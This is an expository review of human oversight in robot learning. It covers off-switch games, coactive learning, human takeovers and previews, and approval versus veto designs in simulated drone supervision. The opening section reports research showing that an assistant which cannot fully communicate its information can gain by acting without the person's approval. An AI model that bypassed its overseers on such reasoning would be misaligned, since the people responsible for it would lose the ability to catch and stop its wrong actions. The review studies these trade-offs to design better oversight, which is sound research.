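The original game assumes that the person knows what the action is worth. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, a software assistant has some code for deleting files. The code works on either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of the operating system, and the two are equally likely. The person knows which version the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. Running the code is worth:

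| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits, and the person can't tell which code it has. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so the person refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so the person agrees. The average across the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs code for 1.0 without asking and waits only with code for 2.0, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, so bypassing the person is the better policy even though the person is perfectly rational.

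If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, the person would approve only the two matching cases, and the average would rise to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues show more generally that an assistant that can communicate everything it has observed can safely leave the decision to the person. Partial communication is less dependable, and in some cases the assistant's best policy is then to defer less often.

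A preview of a robot arm's path gives a teacher only part of the robot's information. It shows where the gripper will go, but not whether the arm's force sensor has detected that the ring is slipping. A teacher who sees only the path could approve a plan that they would have had reason to reject if they had seen the sensor reading.

### Returning a slightly better plan

When the teacher edits a plan, the robot can use the change to improve its next proposal. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, developed a general method for this:

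1. The system receives a task and proposes the plan with the highest score under its current weights.
2. The person accepts the plan or returns a better one, which doesn't have to be the best possible.
3. The system updates its weights:

   new weights = old weights + features of the returned plan − features of the proposed plan.

Bajcsy and colleagues later used the same rule for pushes on a robot arm, with α (their step size) set to 1. In coactive learning, α is instead the share of the possible improvement that the person achieves. If the proposed plan scores 60 and the best possible plan scores 100, a person with α = 0.1 has to return a plan that scores at least 64. If their plan scores 61, the shortfall is 3.

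The theory measures *regret*, which is how much worse the proposed plan is than the best possible one. Averaged over T rounds,

average regret ≤ 2RW/(α√T) + (average shortfall)/α,

where R is the maximum length of a plan's list of features, treated as a vector, and W is the length of the vector of true weights. The bound also assumes that the person's true score is a weighted sum of those features.

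Each proposal has the highest score under the current weights, so the person's correction never pushes the weights further in the direction they already point. This keeps the length of the learned weights below 2R√T. Every improvement also adds its true gain to the dot product of the learned weights and the true ones, which can't exceed the product of their lengths. The total gain over T rounds is therefore at most 2RW√T, which grows more slowly than T, so the person can't keep finding large improvements.

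Suppose R and W are both 1, so the score of any plan is between −1 and 1. If the person always achieves half the possible improvement, the bound on average regret is 0.4 after 100 rounds and 0.2 after 400. If they always achieve only a tenth, the bound after 100 rounds is 2, which guarantees nothing because it is the whole range of the score, and it takes 10,000 rounds to fall to 0.2. An average shortfall of 0.05 adds 0.1 to the bound in the first case and 0.5 in the second, regardless of the number of rounds. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no method can improve on the 1/√T rate in general.

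The system doesn't need to know α, but somebody has to return improvements. Shivaswamy and Joachims checked this with records of 16 students' Google searches. Moving the clicked results to the top made the ranking better for about 60 per cent of queries and worse for about 10 per cent.

Two later papers deal with cases where the assumptions fail. Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, study problems in which even an expert can make only small local improvements, and measure the effort the expert spends. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) covers cases where the person and the system do not both know every relevant feature, and lets the person criticise examples as well as improve them.

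### Coactive learning on robot arms

*Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) applied the method to robots at a grocery checkout. Jain and colleagues (2016) added household chores and a second robot. The software ranks possible paths and shows them on a tablet, and the user clicks the first one that is better than the top-ranked one. The user can also correct a single point on the path by moving the arm by hand while its motors cancel out its weight, or by dragging a marker on a screen. The features describe the objects as well as the movement, so the robot can learn to keep liquids away from electronics and carry eggs close to the counter.

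To test the method, experts rated 3,400 paths from 1 to 5. Over 20 rounds of feedback, starting from nothing, the software's top-ranked path averaged 89 per cent of the best available rating in the grocery tasks and 85 per cent in the household tasks. A comparison method that treated every correction as the best possible path reached 45 and 54 per cent. This supports treating a corrected path as an improvement rather than the best possible one.

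Five students then trained the checkout robot on ten tasks, taking an average of 5.5 minutes per task. These students and two others who trained the household robot averaged about three re-rankings and two corrected points per task. They relied more on correcting points when tasks were difficult. Most of them gave the paths they had taught an average rating between 3.5 and 4.4 out of 5, but one gave an average of 3.0. Few people took part, and they could take as long as they liked because nothing in the scene was moving.

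### Previews while the robot keeps moving

A driver can't stop to approve every turn of the wheel. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) show a human teacher the robot's predicted path while it moves, which amounts to a series of very short veto windows. In their driving simulator, dots on the road show where the car will go over the next ten steps, or one second. The dots are green if the path is safe and red if it leads to a crash. The car carries on unless the teacher takes over.

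The method also gets more training data from each takeover. The software predicts the states the car would have reached if it had kept repeating its current action. It records that the teacher's action was better than the car's in the current state and the next few predicted ones, then trains the policy to copy the teacher and to prefer the teacher's action in all those states. If a car is drifting towards a barrier, for example, and the teacher turns the wheel once, the car also learns what to do slightly closer to the barrier, where the teacher never let it go.

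Software that extends a correction too few steps ahead misses dangerous states, but if it extends the correction too far, the teacher's action may no longer be right. A gentle turn that works ten metres from a barrier won't work at one metre. In driving, extending corrections four steps ahead worked best.

Five students with driving licences each trained the car for 10,000 steps, or about 12 minutes, and were in control 29 per cent of the time. The resulting policies completed 76 per cent of test drives on their own, compared with 46 per cent for the best earlier method, 45 per cent for ThriftyDAgger and 1 per cent for Expert Intervention Learning, which treats undisturbed driving as approval. In a simulated task much like ring-threading, with a program as the teacher, the method reached 51 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the best earlier method and 60 per cent for the teacher.

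Most of this improvement came from what the software learned from each takeover, not from the preview. In a further test, a program acted as the driving teacher and decided when to take over by checking the predicted path. With this same check in place, the full method succeeded 81 per cent of the time, while a version that only copied the teacher's actions succeeded 42 per cent of the time.

### Previews in a headset

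In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on a physical robot arm. Their system, PHIL, uses a headset to display the gripper's predicted path in the real workspace, because depth is hard to judge on a flat screen. The preview covers the next 30 actions, or 1.5 seconds, and updates every half-second while the arm moves. The teacher holds down a trigger to take over and releases it once the predicted path looks acceptable.

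During a takeover, the policy keeps predicting what it would have done. The software pairs each rejected prediction with the 30 actions that the robot carried out from the same position, most or all of them the teacher's. It then trains the policy to prefer the actions carried out. Unlike Cai and colleagues' method, this doesn't require assuming that the teacher's action would also be right in later states.

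The tasks were to pick up a banana, fold a towel, put a carrot in a pot and put a lemon in a drawer. Each method learned from five runs with corrections, and each result comes from 25 test runs. Averaged over the tasks and different numbers of initial demonstrations, PHIL succeeded 70.3 per cent of the time with one kind of policy, and HG-DAgger 44.0 per cent. With X-VLA, a vision-language-action model, PHIL succeeded 76.9 per cent of the time and HG-DAgger 57.8 per cent.

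In those comparisons, however, only PHIL's teacher had a preview, and PHIL also used a different training method. Jiang and colleagues separated the two in the tests with the fewest demonstrations. The table shows success rates in per cent:

| Task | Copying, no preview | Copying, preview | Preference training, no preview | Preference training, preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 56 | 56 | 48 | 56 |
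| Towel | 48 | 40 | 36 | 68 |
| Carrot | 24 | 28 | 24 | 52 |
| Lemon | 20 | 36 | 16 | 40 |
| Average | 37 | 40 | 31 | 54 |

When the robot only copied the teacher's corrections, the preview made little difference on average. It helped much more when the robot also learned from the rejected predictions. One likely reason is that without a preview, the teacher often steps in after the error, so the "better" movement starts by backing out of the error. A robot trained to prefer that movement may learn to back away when nothing is wrong. Among robots that copied corrections, those taught without a preview made 214 unnecessary recovery movements in 120 successful runs, and those taught with one made 21.

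But a preview that prevents mistakes also prevents the teacher from demonstrating recovery movements, which are useful when the robot does make a mistake. When Jiang and colleagues combined two runs with a preview and three without, simple copying averaged 52 per cent, almost as good as PHIL. On the lemon task it reached 60 per cent, against PHIL's 40. Preference training averaged only 12 per cent on the same mixture. With 25 test runs, each success counts for 4 percentage points, and all the methods learned each task from the same few recorded runs, so another set of corrections might change the order.

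### Fast tasks and wrong predictions

Some tasks are too fast for a person to approve each action. Wängberg and colleagues mention stock trading in milliseconds, where a person can't process the information in time. A robot catching a falling cup has the same problem. The rolling previews avoid the delay by replacing approval with a veto window of about a second, in which the teacher has to notice the problem, decide and take over. This doesn't work if the teacher is looking elsewhere. For slower tasks, a robot can ask for approval of the whole plan once, before it starts. Some robots save more time by showing a plan only when they are unsure of it.

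A preview can also be wrong. Cai and colleagues' simplest predictor assumes that all the other cars stand still, which is reasonable for one second but not for ten. The method still reached 78 per cent with this predictor, compared with 81 per cent when it looked ahead using the simulator itself. In driving, it also beat the earlier methods when the researchers added random errors of up to 25 per cent to the predictions, but in the ring task it tolerated only half as much. Random errors are probably easier to handle than consistent ones. Software that always assumes the gripper will hold, for example, will show the teacher the same convincing path every time the ring is about to slip.

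PHIL's arm carries out only the first ten of the 30 actions in its preview before a new prediction replaces the rest, so a teacher may step in to prevent a movement that the robot would never have made. The preview also shows the gripper's path but not what will happen to the objects it touches.

Even a correct plan can fail when the robot carries it out, as some did in KnowNo's kitchen trials. A teacher who has approved a plan therefore still needs a way to stop the arm once it is moving.

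## How much the robot learns from each human input

Questions, corrections and previews all take a teacher's time, so it matters how much the robot learns from each one. In 2009, Chernova and Veloso measured this for questions and corrections by teaching the same simulated car in five ways. The car never announced its actions for approval, so the experiment did not test previews.

### One car, five ways of teaching

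The car drove at a fixed 60 miles an hour on a road with three traffic lanes and a shoulder on each side. The other cars travelled at 20 to 40 miles an hour, so it had to weave between them or pass on the shoulder. Its distance readings contained random noise. In this experiment, a demonstration was a single action (stay, left or right) paired with the state in which the teacher chose it. Every version of the car started with the same 300 demonstrations, which took about a minute of continuous driving.

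After every 100 new demonstrations, Chernova and Veloso tested the car for 1,000 time steps on a stretch of road it hadn't trained on. They compared its choice of lanes with the teacher's and measured the percentage of time it was touching another car. The teacher never touched another car. A car that always drove straight ahead and hit everything in the middle lane would score 30 per cent.

| Source of the demonstrations | Total, including the first 300 | Time in collision, final test |
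|---|---|---|
| Teacher guesses what the car needs | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Car asks, using one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Car asks, using several thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher corrects mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Car asks and teacher corrects | 703 | 0% |

Excluding the 300 demonstrations common to both, the car with several thresholds needed 204 demonstrations, while the teacher who had to guess gave 1,000. Guessing also made progress erratic. After 500 demonstrations, the guessing teacher's car had learned to stay on the empty left shoulder. After 600, it preferred the centre lane but hadn't learned to avoid the cars there, and it spent 38.8 per cent of the test in collision, which is worse than driving straight ahead.

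Asking helped much less when the trigger was badly suited to the task. The car with one fixed threshold needed 708 new demonstrations, even though Chernova and Veloso had tried several thresholds by hand and reported the best one.

The two cars that only asked questions never eliminated their last few collisions. These collisions came from bad lane changes that the cars made confidently, without asking. A teacher who could only demonstrate the next action couldn't fix the problem either, because the car had already made the bad decision by the time it collided. Corrections apply to that earlier decision, and both methods that included them reached zero collisions.

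The timing of questions and corrections in the combined method fits this explanation. The car asked most of its questions in the first few minutes, when nearly everything was unfamiliar. It rarely asked any towards the end of the hour and a half of training, and corrections made up 73 per cent of the last 100 demonstrations.

Chernova and Veloso say that requests supplied 83 per cent of the combined method's demonstrations. That figure must include the 300 starting demonstrations, because otherwise the whole session would have had only about 69 corrections, fewer than the 73 in the last hundred. With them included, the car asked for about 283 demonstrations and the teacher added about 120 corrections, so requests supplied roughly 70 per cent of the interactive data.

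A car taught only by corrections learned to drive without collisions from 156 fewer demonstrations than a car taught by both corrections and questions. Chernova and Veloso attribute the difference to questions about states where the car would have done the right thing anyway. But the car taught only by corrections had 278 collisions during training, compared with 188 for the car taught by both. The demonstration count also leaves out the time the teacher spent watching without correcting anything.

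The only teacher in the experiment was one of the authors, who knew how the software chose its questions. The simulator paused for every question and ran at two-fifths of normal speed for the car taught by corrections alone, so neither kind of input had to be quick. The cars that only asked finished when they ran out of questions, even if they still hit things, while the corrected car finished when the teacher had nothing left to correct. The totals of 504 and 547 are therefore the amounts of human input needed to reach two different levels of skill.

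### Threading a ring and routing a cable

Hoque and colleagues compared ThriftyDAgger, in which the robot calls the teacher when a situation is novel or risky, with HG-DAgger, in which the teacher decides when to take over. In the ring-threading task, the robot trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded on its own in 73 of 100 attempts, and the one trained with HG-DAgger in 57. They also had a physical surgical robot lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, guided only by small camera images. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, while a policy that only copied the initial demonstrations never succeeded. They conclude that the robot's requests were at least as informative as takeovers chosen by a person who knew the task.

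However, the teacher did more work with ThriftyDAgger in the ring comparison, performing an average of 43.6 actions in successful training attempts, compared with 20.3 for HG-DAgger. The gap in total actions was similar over the whole of training. The table leaves out the 2,687 demonstrated actions that every method started with.

| Method | Takeovers | Further actions by the teacher | Successes in 100 attempts |
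|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, with extra demonstrations | none | 1,317 | 24 |
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 87 | 936 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 60 | 2,555 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73 |

ThriftyDAgger succeeded 16 more times than HG-DAgger, but it also used about 2,400 more actions from its teacher. HG-DAgger might have done as well with the same amount of data. However, HG-DAgger's teacher had to watch the robot for all 10,000 steps of practice, while ThriftyDAgger's teacher was needed for fewer than half of them. Which method learns more from each human input depends on whether watching counts as input.

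The rows for extra demonstrations, SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger are easier to compare because all three used between 1,300 and 1,700 further actions. Only HG-DAgger had many more than 24 successes. SafeDAgger's takeovers averaged fewer than five actions, which may be too short to show the robot how to recover. The robot's requests for help didn't guarantee useful data, and here letting a person choose when to step in worked much better than a poor automatic trigger.

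ThriftyDAgger with only its novelty score reached 49 successes with 936 actions, and LazyDAgger reached almost the same number with 996. The full method reached 73 but used more than four times as many actions. Later improvements may simply take more actions than earlier ones, although these are different methods and each seems to have been trained only once.

Effort was closer to equal in the cable task, with 347 further actions for ThriftyDAgger and 301 for HG-DAgger, but a difference of two successes in 15 attempts could easily be luck. In a third task, stacking one block on another in simulation, ThriftyDAgger succeeded 52 times in 100 and HG-DAgger 56, even though ThriftyDAgger's teacher performed 4,196 further actions and HG-DAgger's 2,858. The three tasks suggest that a good automatic trigger can choose when a human should step in about as well as a watching person can, but they don't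 show that the robot learns more from each human action.

### Labels given without control

Laskey and colleagues (2016) found that one kind of interactive teaching was worse than plain demonstration. They had ten students train a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster of four, until its centre was at least 10 centimetres from all the others. The arm could only rotate and extend, and a neural network controlled it using images from an overhead camera.

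Each student first steered the arm through 20 runs with a game controller. In one condition, the student then steered it through 40 more. In the other, the arm carried out 40 runs by itself, in two rounds of 20, and the student labelled them afterwards. To label a run, the student watched it at half speed and used a mouse to show how the arm should have moved, much as in the original version of DAgger. After all 60 runs, the policies trained on demonstrations alone succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, and those trained partly on labels about 40 per cent.

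Poor labels were probably one reason. Like the pilots in the drone experiments, the students couldn't see the effect of the movements they suggested. Laskey and colleagues asked five of the students to steer five runs and then to match their own movements using the labelling screen. The correlation between the steered movements and the labels was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extension, where 1 would be a perfect match.

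The partly trained arm also got into positions where it needed to reverse or change direction sharply, which rarely happened when the students steered it themselves. This made the labelled data harder to learn from. On runs held back from training, the average error in extension was 3.4 millimetres for the policies trained on labels and 2.1 for those trained on the students' steering, although each group was tested on its own kind of data.

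Many of the labels can also come from situations the robot should have avoided. Laskey and colleagues give the example of a racing car at a fork between a paved road and a muddy track. If an early policy takes the track, the teacher labels one mistake at the fork and then a long series of actions on the mud. A simple policy may fit the mud labels well but keep taking the track. For a small artificial problem based on this idea, they prove that the learner has some chance of never recovering, even with unlimited labels, whereas plain demonstrations would eventually teach it the right policy. A more flexible policy could learn both the fork and the mud, but might need more data.

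These problems are much smaller when the teacher takes over. The teacher feels or sees the robot respond, and can drive off the muddy track instead of labelling every metre of it. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that human-gated methods tend to perform well, even though a long takeover may carry the robot far from anywhere its own policy would take it. The students' result is therefore evidence against labelling without control, but it is little evidence about the takeovers in HG-DAgger or ThriftyDAgger.

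But takeovers are imperfect data too. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of remote control supervised simulated robots on three tasks. For every participant, interventions were less efficient than demonstrations, relative to the length of the best possible path. The person's action was better than the one the robot had intended in 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, so at the low end a correction was hardly more likely to be an improvement than not.

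People in that study tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, so their corrections may often have started from an awkward position. A robot that copies every corrective action exactly will also copy a lot of fumbling. For this reason, *Q-OIL* treats corrections as soft guidance.

### When interaction helps at all

All this assumes that interaction has an advantage over a good set of recordings. Foster and colleagues showed that interaction has no general advantage over their version of copying when the policy model can represent the teacher's behaviour and the same rule applies at every time step. This holds even if each mistake takes only one step to correct, as long as both methods get the same number of runs.

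For example, suppose the ring starts upside down in one run out of 100 and then needs a different grip throughout. The robot can't affect how often this happens, so it will need 100 runs on average to encounter an upside-down ring, whether it learns from recordings or asks for help. Until then, it has no reason to ask about upside-down rings.

This limit applies in general, but Foster and colleagues also construct some problems where interaction helps enormously. In one, the teacher's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but any wrong first action has a simple remedy. A robot that only copies the teacher has to learn the whole pattern, while a robot trained with DAgger can get the first action wrong, learn the remedy and still do as well as the teacher.

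In another construction, visiting a certain state would reveal which of two possible policies the teacher follows. The teacher never goes there, so no recording includes it. DAgger doesn't go there either, because it only labels the states its policy reaches. A robot that deliberately looked for informative states would learn the answer almost immediately. This is the theoretical case closest to Simon's questions about paper shapes, where the robot set up the example it most needed to ask about. Foster and colleagues admit that the constructions are somewhat contrived.

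Laskey and colleagues' simulations give some evidence about what happens when a policy model can't represent the teacher, a case that remains largely open. In 100 random grid worlds with a perfect simulated teacher, labeling the states the robot itself visited gave clearly better results than using the teacher's demonstrations when the policy was a simple linear model. With deep decision trees, both methods did equally well. Interaction may therefore help most when the robot's model is limited, because such a model can't be accurate everywhere and needs to be accurate in the states the robot actually visits.

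Counting whole runs also hides a possible advantage of asking about single states, because many states in a run are nearly identical and hardly need separate labels. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual labels instead. In their algorithm, STAGGER, the robot carries out a run, picks one of the visited states at random and asks the teacher what to do there. It updates its policy after each answer, so the next question reflects what it has learned.

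Let T again be the number of steps in a run and u the recovery constant, and let N be the number of labels. Let R be the most a run can be worth, and let C be the cost of one label divided by the cost of one demonstrated action. Leaving out a factor that depends mainly on the number of candidate policies, the guarantees are

extra cost with STAGGER ≤ uT/N

extra cost with copying, for the same teaching cost ≤ RT/(CN).

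The C appears in the second line because N labels cost as much as CN demonstrated actions. STAGGER has the better guarantee when C is well below R/u. In a task with 100 steps worth at most 1 each, R is 100. If the teacher can repair any mistake in five steps, u is 5, and a label can cost up to about 20 times as much as a demonstrated action before copying has the better guarantee. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, u is close to 100 and the limit falls to about 1. Interaction then has no advantage in these bounds, because Li and Zhang expect a label to cost at least as much as a demonstrated action.

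Whether 20 is a generous limit depends on how quickly people act and label. Suppose a teacher with a controller supplies five actions a second, but takes five seconds to understand a frozen scene and label it. C is then 25, so copying has the better guarantee. The theory also assumes that every label is right, but some of the students' mouse labels were wrong. Li and Zhang note that a short takeover may take less effort than labelling each of its states separately, but they leave that case, the most important one for ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger, for later work.

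The tests of STAGGER used four simulated walking and running robots, a trained network as the teacher, and runs of 1,000 steps. On several tasks, STAGGER matched or beat copying while using half as many labels. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks.

### Demonstrations first, then questions

Nearly all the interactive methods in these experiments start with ordinary demonstrations, and Li and Zhang show why this can be better than relying on demonstrations or interaction alone. In their example, a robot must travel along the edge of a cliff. A wrong action at the edge sends it over, and the run fails. Occasionally the robot ends up on a safe slope by chance. A wrong action there takes it to a rest area, where it stays for the rest of the run unless it knows how to leave.

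A teacher who demonstrates the route never makes the mistake that leads to the rest area, so the recordings don't show how to leave it. A robot that copies them needs examples from nearly every part of the slope to avoid the rest area. A robot that starts with no demonstrations and learns only by asking keeps going over the cliff before it has seen much of the route, so most of its questions are about the first few steps.

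If the robot starts with enough demonstrations to stay on the cliff edge, it can safely wander into the rest area and ask how to get out. One answer is enough, because the rest area is a single state. Li and Zhang prove that combining demonstrations and questions in this way can reach the teacher's performance with a small fraction of the human effort that either would require alone. In a simulated version with 200 states on the edge and 1,000 on the slope, a robot that received 800 demonstrated actions and then asked questions learned much faster than one that used only demonstrations or only questions, for the same total human effort. With only 200 demonstrated actions, the robot still had to explore the dangerous edge first.

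The researchers designed the cliff to illustrate this point. The advantage was smaller on the walking robots, where nobody had arranged the states. When a label cost twice as much as a demonstrated action, a suitable mixture of labels and demonstrations did better than either alone. But the researchers tried giving an eighth, a quarter and a half of the labels to demonstrations, and somebody teaching a new robot wouldn't know in advance which share to choose.

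### Comparisons at equal effort

The fairest test would give several people the same amount of time with each method and then compare the robots. The AIM experiments by Cai and colleagues come close to this. They gave each method 2,000 steps of the teacher's attention, including time spent watching, but used trained networks as teachers instead of people. HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger both succeeded in about 60 per cent of test drives, compared with 33 per cent for a policy that copied 2,000 demonstrated actions.

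HG-DAgger's teacher was in control for only about 900 of its 2,000 steps, so the method achieved about the same result as ThriftyDAgger with less than half as many teacher actions. In the grid world with doors, HG-DAgger collected only about 200 actions in the same period of attention and reached 20 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for ThriftyDAgger and 1 per cent for copying. Watching seems to be a good use of the teacher's time only when it leads to frequent, useful corrections.

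Cai and colleagues also checked the quality of the data directly by training new policies from scratch on only the actions that AIM had requested. These policies did about as well as policies trained on the same number of actions from PVP, a human-gated method. A robot can apparently learn to ask for data as informative as what a teacher who watches constantly would choose to give. But the teachers in this test were simulated. They never got distracted and stepped in according to a fixed rule, so the result may not carry over to people.

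Some recent work on more complex robots holds the amount of data equal instead. The humanoid in *DreamVLA* started with 200 expert trajectories and got another 200 corrective ones in each round of DAgger. Plain copying never succeeded on two of the tasks, even with 600 additional trajectories. With DAgger, success on those tasks rose to 17 and 1 per cent after one round, 30 and 7 per cent after two, and finally 54 and 18 per cent. This is strong evidence that recoveries can contain information that repeated good performances don't. The experiment doesn't measure human time, because the teacher was a program and the researchers kept only corrective trajectories that ended in success.

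In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026), a physical robot learned to fold boxes. It scored only 24 per cent after training on demonstrations. The researchers then collected corrections in rounds of 1 to 1.5 hours, which they describe as crucial. Comparing results before and after the corrections can't show how much the same hours of further demonstrations would have helped.

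In each round, 80 per cent of their training data came from the previous round, 10 per cent from new interventions and 10 per cent from the rest of the same runs. This mix worked better than training on whole runs or on interventions alone. HG-DAgger discards everything the robot does by itself, which would have lost useful data in this task.

*TILDE* (2026) compares corrections from a person with corrections from a model. Its system, AutoDAgger, monitors the robot and takes over automatically. In a dishcloth-folding task, 60 automatically corrected runs produced the same score as 30 runs with human-gated corrections, so a run corrected by a person was worth about two automatically corrected ones. But AutoDAgger collected usable runs up to twice as fast, so the two sets took a similar amount of time to collect, and the automatic set didn't need a person to watch the robot.

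## Mistakes during learning and the chance to stop them

Measures of how much a robot learns from each input don't count the damage it does while learning. Chernova and Veloso's car eventually stopped hitting other cars whether its teacher only corrected it or also answered its questions, but during training it had 278 collisions with corrections alone and 188 when the teacher also answered questions. The damage depends on how many harmful actions a robot attempts and what share of them a person stops in time.

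A design can limit a robot's mistakes during learning but give the teacher little chance to stop them, or do the reverse. Suppose a robot attempts 20 harmful actions in every 1,000, and a watching teacher stops 90 per cent of them, so two get through. Another robot asks whenever it is unsure and attempts only five, but it does more damage because its teacher is in another room and all five get through.

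### How long it takes to stop a robot

To stop an action, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to step in, and then press a button or take the controls. If these four steps take 1.5 seconds, an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 0.75 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 1 metre per second squared adds 0.5²/2 = 0.125 metres, for a total of almost 0.9 metres. At 0.1 metres per second, the total is about 0.16 metres. Designers can limit an untrained arm to the lower speed, since teachers can't react five times as fast to compensate for the higher one.

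The 1.5-second figure applies only if the person is already looking at the robot. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, cites an experiment with simulated robots in which switching between tasks slowed people's responses by several seconds. If a switch adds three seconds, the arm travels 2.25 metres before it starts to brake, and most arms would have finished the movement by then.

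The designs differ in who has to notice the mistake and in what the robot does until the person has reacted:

| Design | Who has to notice the mistake | What the robot does meanwhile | If the teacher isn't paying attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause to ask | The robot's software | Waits | It keeps waiting, but only if it has asked |
| Approval | The teacher, from the plan | Waits | It keeps waiting, unless the teacher agrees without looking |
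| Veto window | The teacher, from the plan | Waits for a set time | It goes ahead |
| Live takeover | The teacher, from the movement | Keeps moving | It goes ahead |

A veto window has to be long enough for the teacher to see the plan and react to it. In the earlier example, a teacher who glanced at the screen every 30 seconds saw about one plan in six within a five-second window. If reacting takes 1.5 seconds, the teacher has to see the plan in the first 3.5 seconds to stop it, so the teacher could stop only about one plan in nine.

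The rolling preview in the PHIL headset leaves even less time to react. It shows the next 1.5 seconds of movement and updates every half-second, so an error first appears when it is between 1 and 1.5 seconds away. A teacher who needs 1.5 seconds to react will usually be slightly late. Teachers in that study still prevented many errors, perhaps because they could often see a path going wrong before it reached the mistake.

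### Approval against veto in the control of aircraft

Most experiments comparing approval with a veto used simulators in which one person supervised several uncrewed aircraft. The participants weren't teaching the aircraft, but they had to notice and stop wrong actions, as a robot's teacher must.

Chen and colleagues describe two studies by Ruff and colleagues with conflicting results. In the first, from 2002, people controlled one, two or four aircraft. They destroyed more targets per missile and their aircraft took less damage when the software needed their approval to act than when they could veto its actions or had manual control. They also understood the situation best with approval and worst with a veto. When the software's advice was right only 95 per cent of the time, people who had to approve it reported a higher workload than people with a veto because they double-checked the advice,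 as approval is meant to make them do.

In the second study, from 2004, approval did not lead to significantly better performance. Participants reported more work under time pressure when they had a veto, but about the same amount with or without time pressure when they gave approval. The researchers had expected a veto to reduce workload when time was short. Participants rarely used the software's help in either design, so the study may not have tested the difference very well.

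*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes an experiment at MIT in which 12 people each supervised four simulated aircraft. Most had military or flying experience. The aircraft had 30 minutes to destroy 19 targets, while new orders added threats, changed assignments and removed some targets. Each person completed an easier session with seven unexpected changes and a harder one with 13.

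There were four designs, with three people using each:

- **Manual:** the schedule appeared as a table, and the person armed and fired every weapon.
- **Timeline:** the person did the same work with a coloured timeline instead of a table.
- **Advice:** the software also highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule.
- **Veto:** the software armed and fired by itself unless the person stopped it within 30 seconds.

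The veto design had the best overall results. In the harder session, it scored significantly higher than the advice design (p = 0.032), but not significantly higher than the other two. Its aircraft also spent the least time waiting for human attention. They waited significantly less than under manual control (p = 0.022), but the differences from the advice and timeline designs fell just short of significance (p = 0.053 and 0.078).

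The drawback of the veto was that people sometimes let the software fire at targets that new orders had taken off the list. Errors of this kind were more common with the veto than with the timeline or the advice, but most common with manual control. There were only eight such errors across all four designs, seven of them in the harder session, and the differences between designs were not statistically significant. With three people per design, one inattentive participant could have changed the ranking.

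The scoring also favoured the veto. The penalty for destroying a forbidden target was 45 points, the value of an average legitimate target. If hitting a friendly target is considered much worse than missing an enemy one, the overall score is a poor guide to which design is safest.

Participants with a veto correctly called off arming or firing 13 times, but used the veto button for only five of these. In the other eight cases they removed the target from the aircraft's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign that people understood the situation instead of just reacting to the button. It also suggests that the 30-second window wasn't the main protection, since people may have caught many of these errors when the new order arrived, before the countdown alerted them.

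The study is a weaker test of approval. In the advice design, which comes closest to it, the software proposed changes to the schedule, but the person still fired every weapon. This design did worst in the harder session because people spent their time trying to fix busy periods far in the future and neglected what was happening at the time. A robot that shows one plan and waits for a yes or no wouldn't necessarily cause the same problem. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a shorter paper on the experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, concludes that a veto may be unsuitable where a wrong action is as serious as releasing a weapon, but may suit reconnaissance.

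*The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (Reynolds, 2009) compared approval and veto designs in an aircraft simulator with three groups: pilots, air traffic controllers, and people with a background in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Performance, workload and awareness of the situation did not differ significantly among the groups. This doesn't show that the designs are equally safe, because a study can easily miss a difference in rare errors.

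Approval can also fail, because the person may miss a problem in the plan. According to Chen and colleagues, Olson and Sarter found in 2001 that pilots under time pressure often consented to a proposed action without noticing conflicts in it, especially when the automation did more than they expected. Similarly, a robot arm might plan to put a cup on a shelf and push a plate aside on the way. A teacher who checks only where the cup will end up could approve the plan without realizing the plate will move.

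In an earlier survey by the same researchers, most airline pilots preferred approval in normal conditions, but a veto when they were short of time, when the task was very complex, or when little depended on it. Preferring a veto in the first two cases is understandable but risky, because a busy person is also less likely to use it in time.

### Automation bias and falling attention

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without looking for evidence against it. In a 2008 experiment by Manzey and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, about half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated system. Waiting for a person's approval can still be better than acting immediately, even if the person sometimes approves bad actions. In the off-switch example, if the person approves all the good actions and half the bad ones, the value of waiting falls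 from 7 to 4, but acting immediately is worth only 1.

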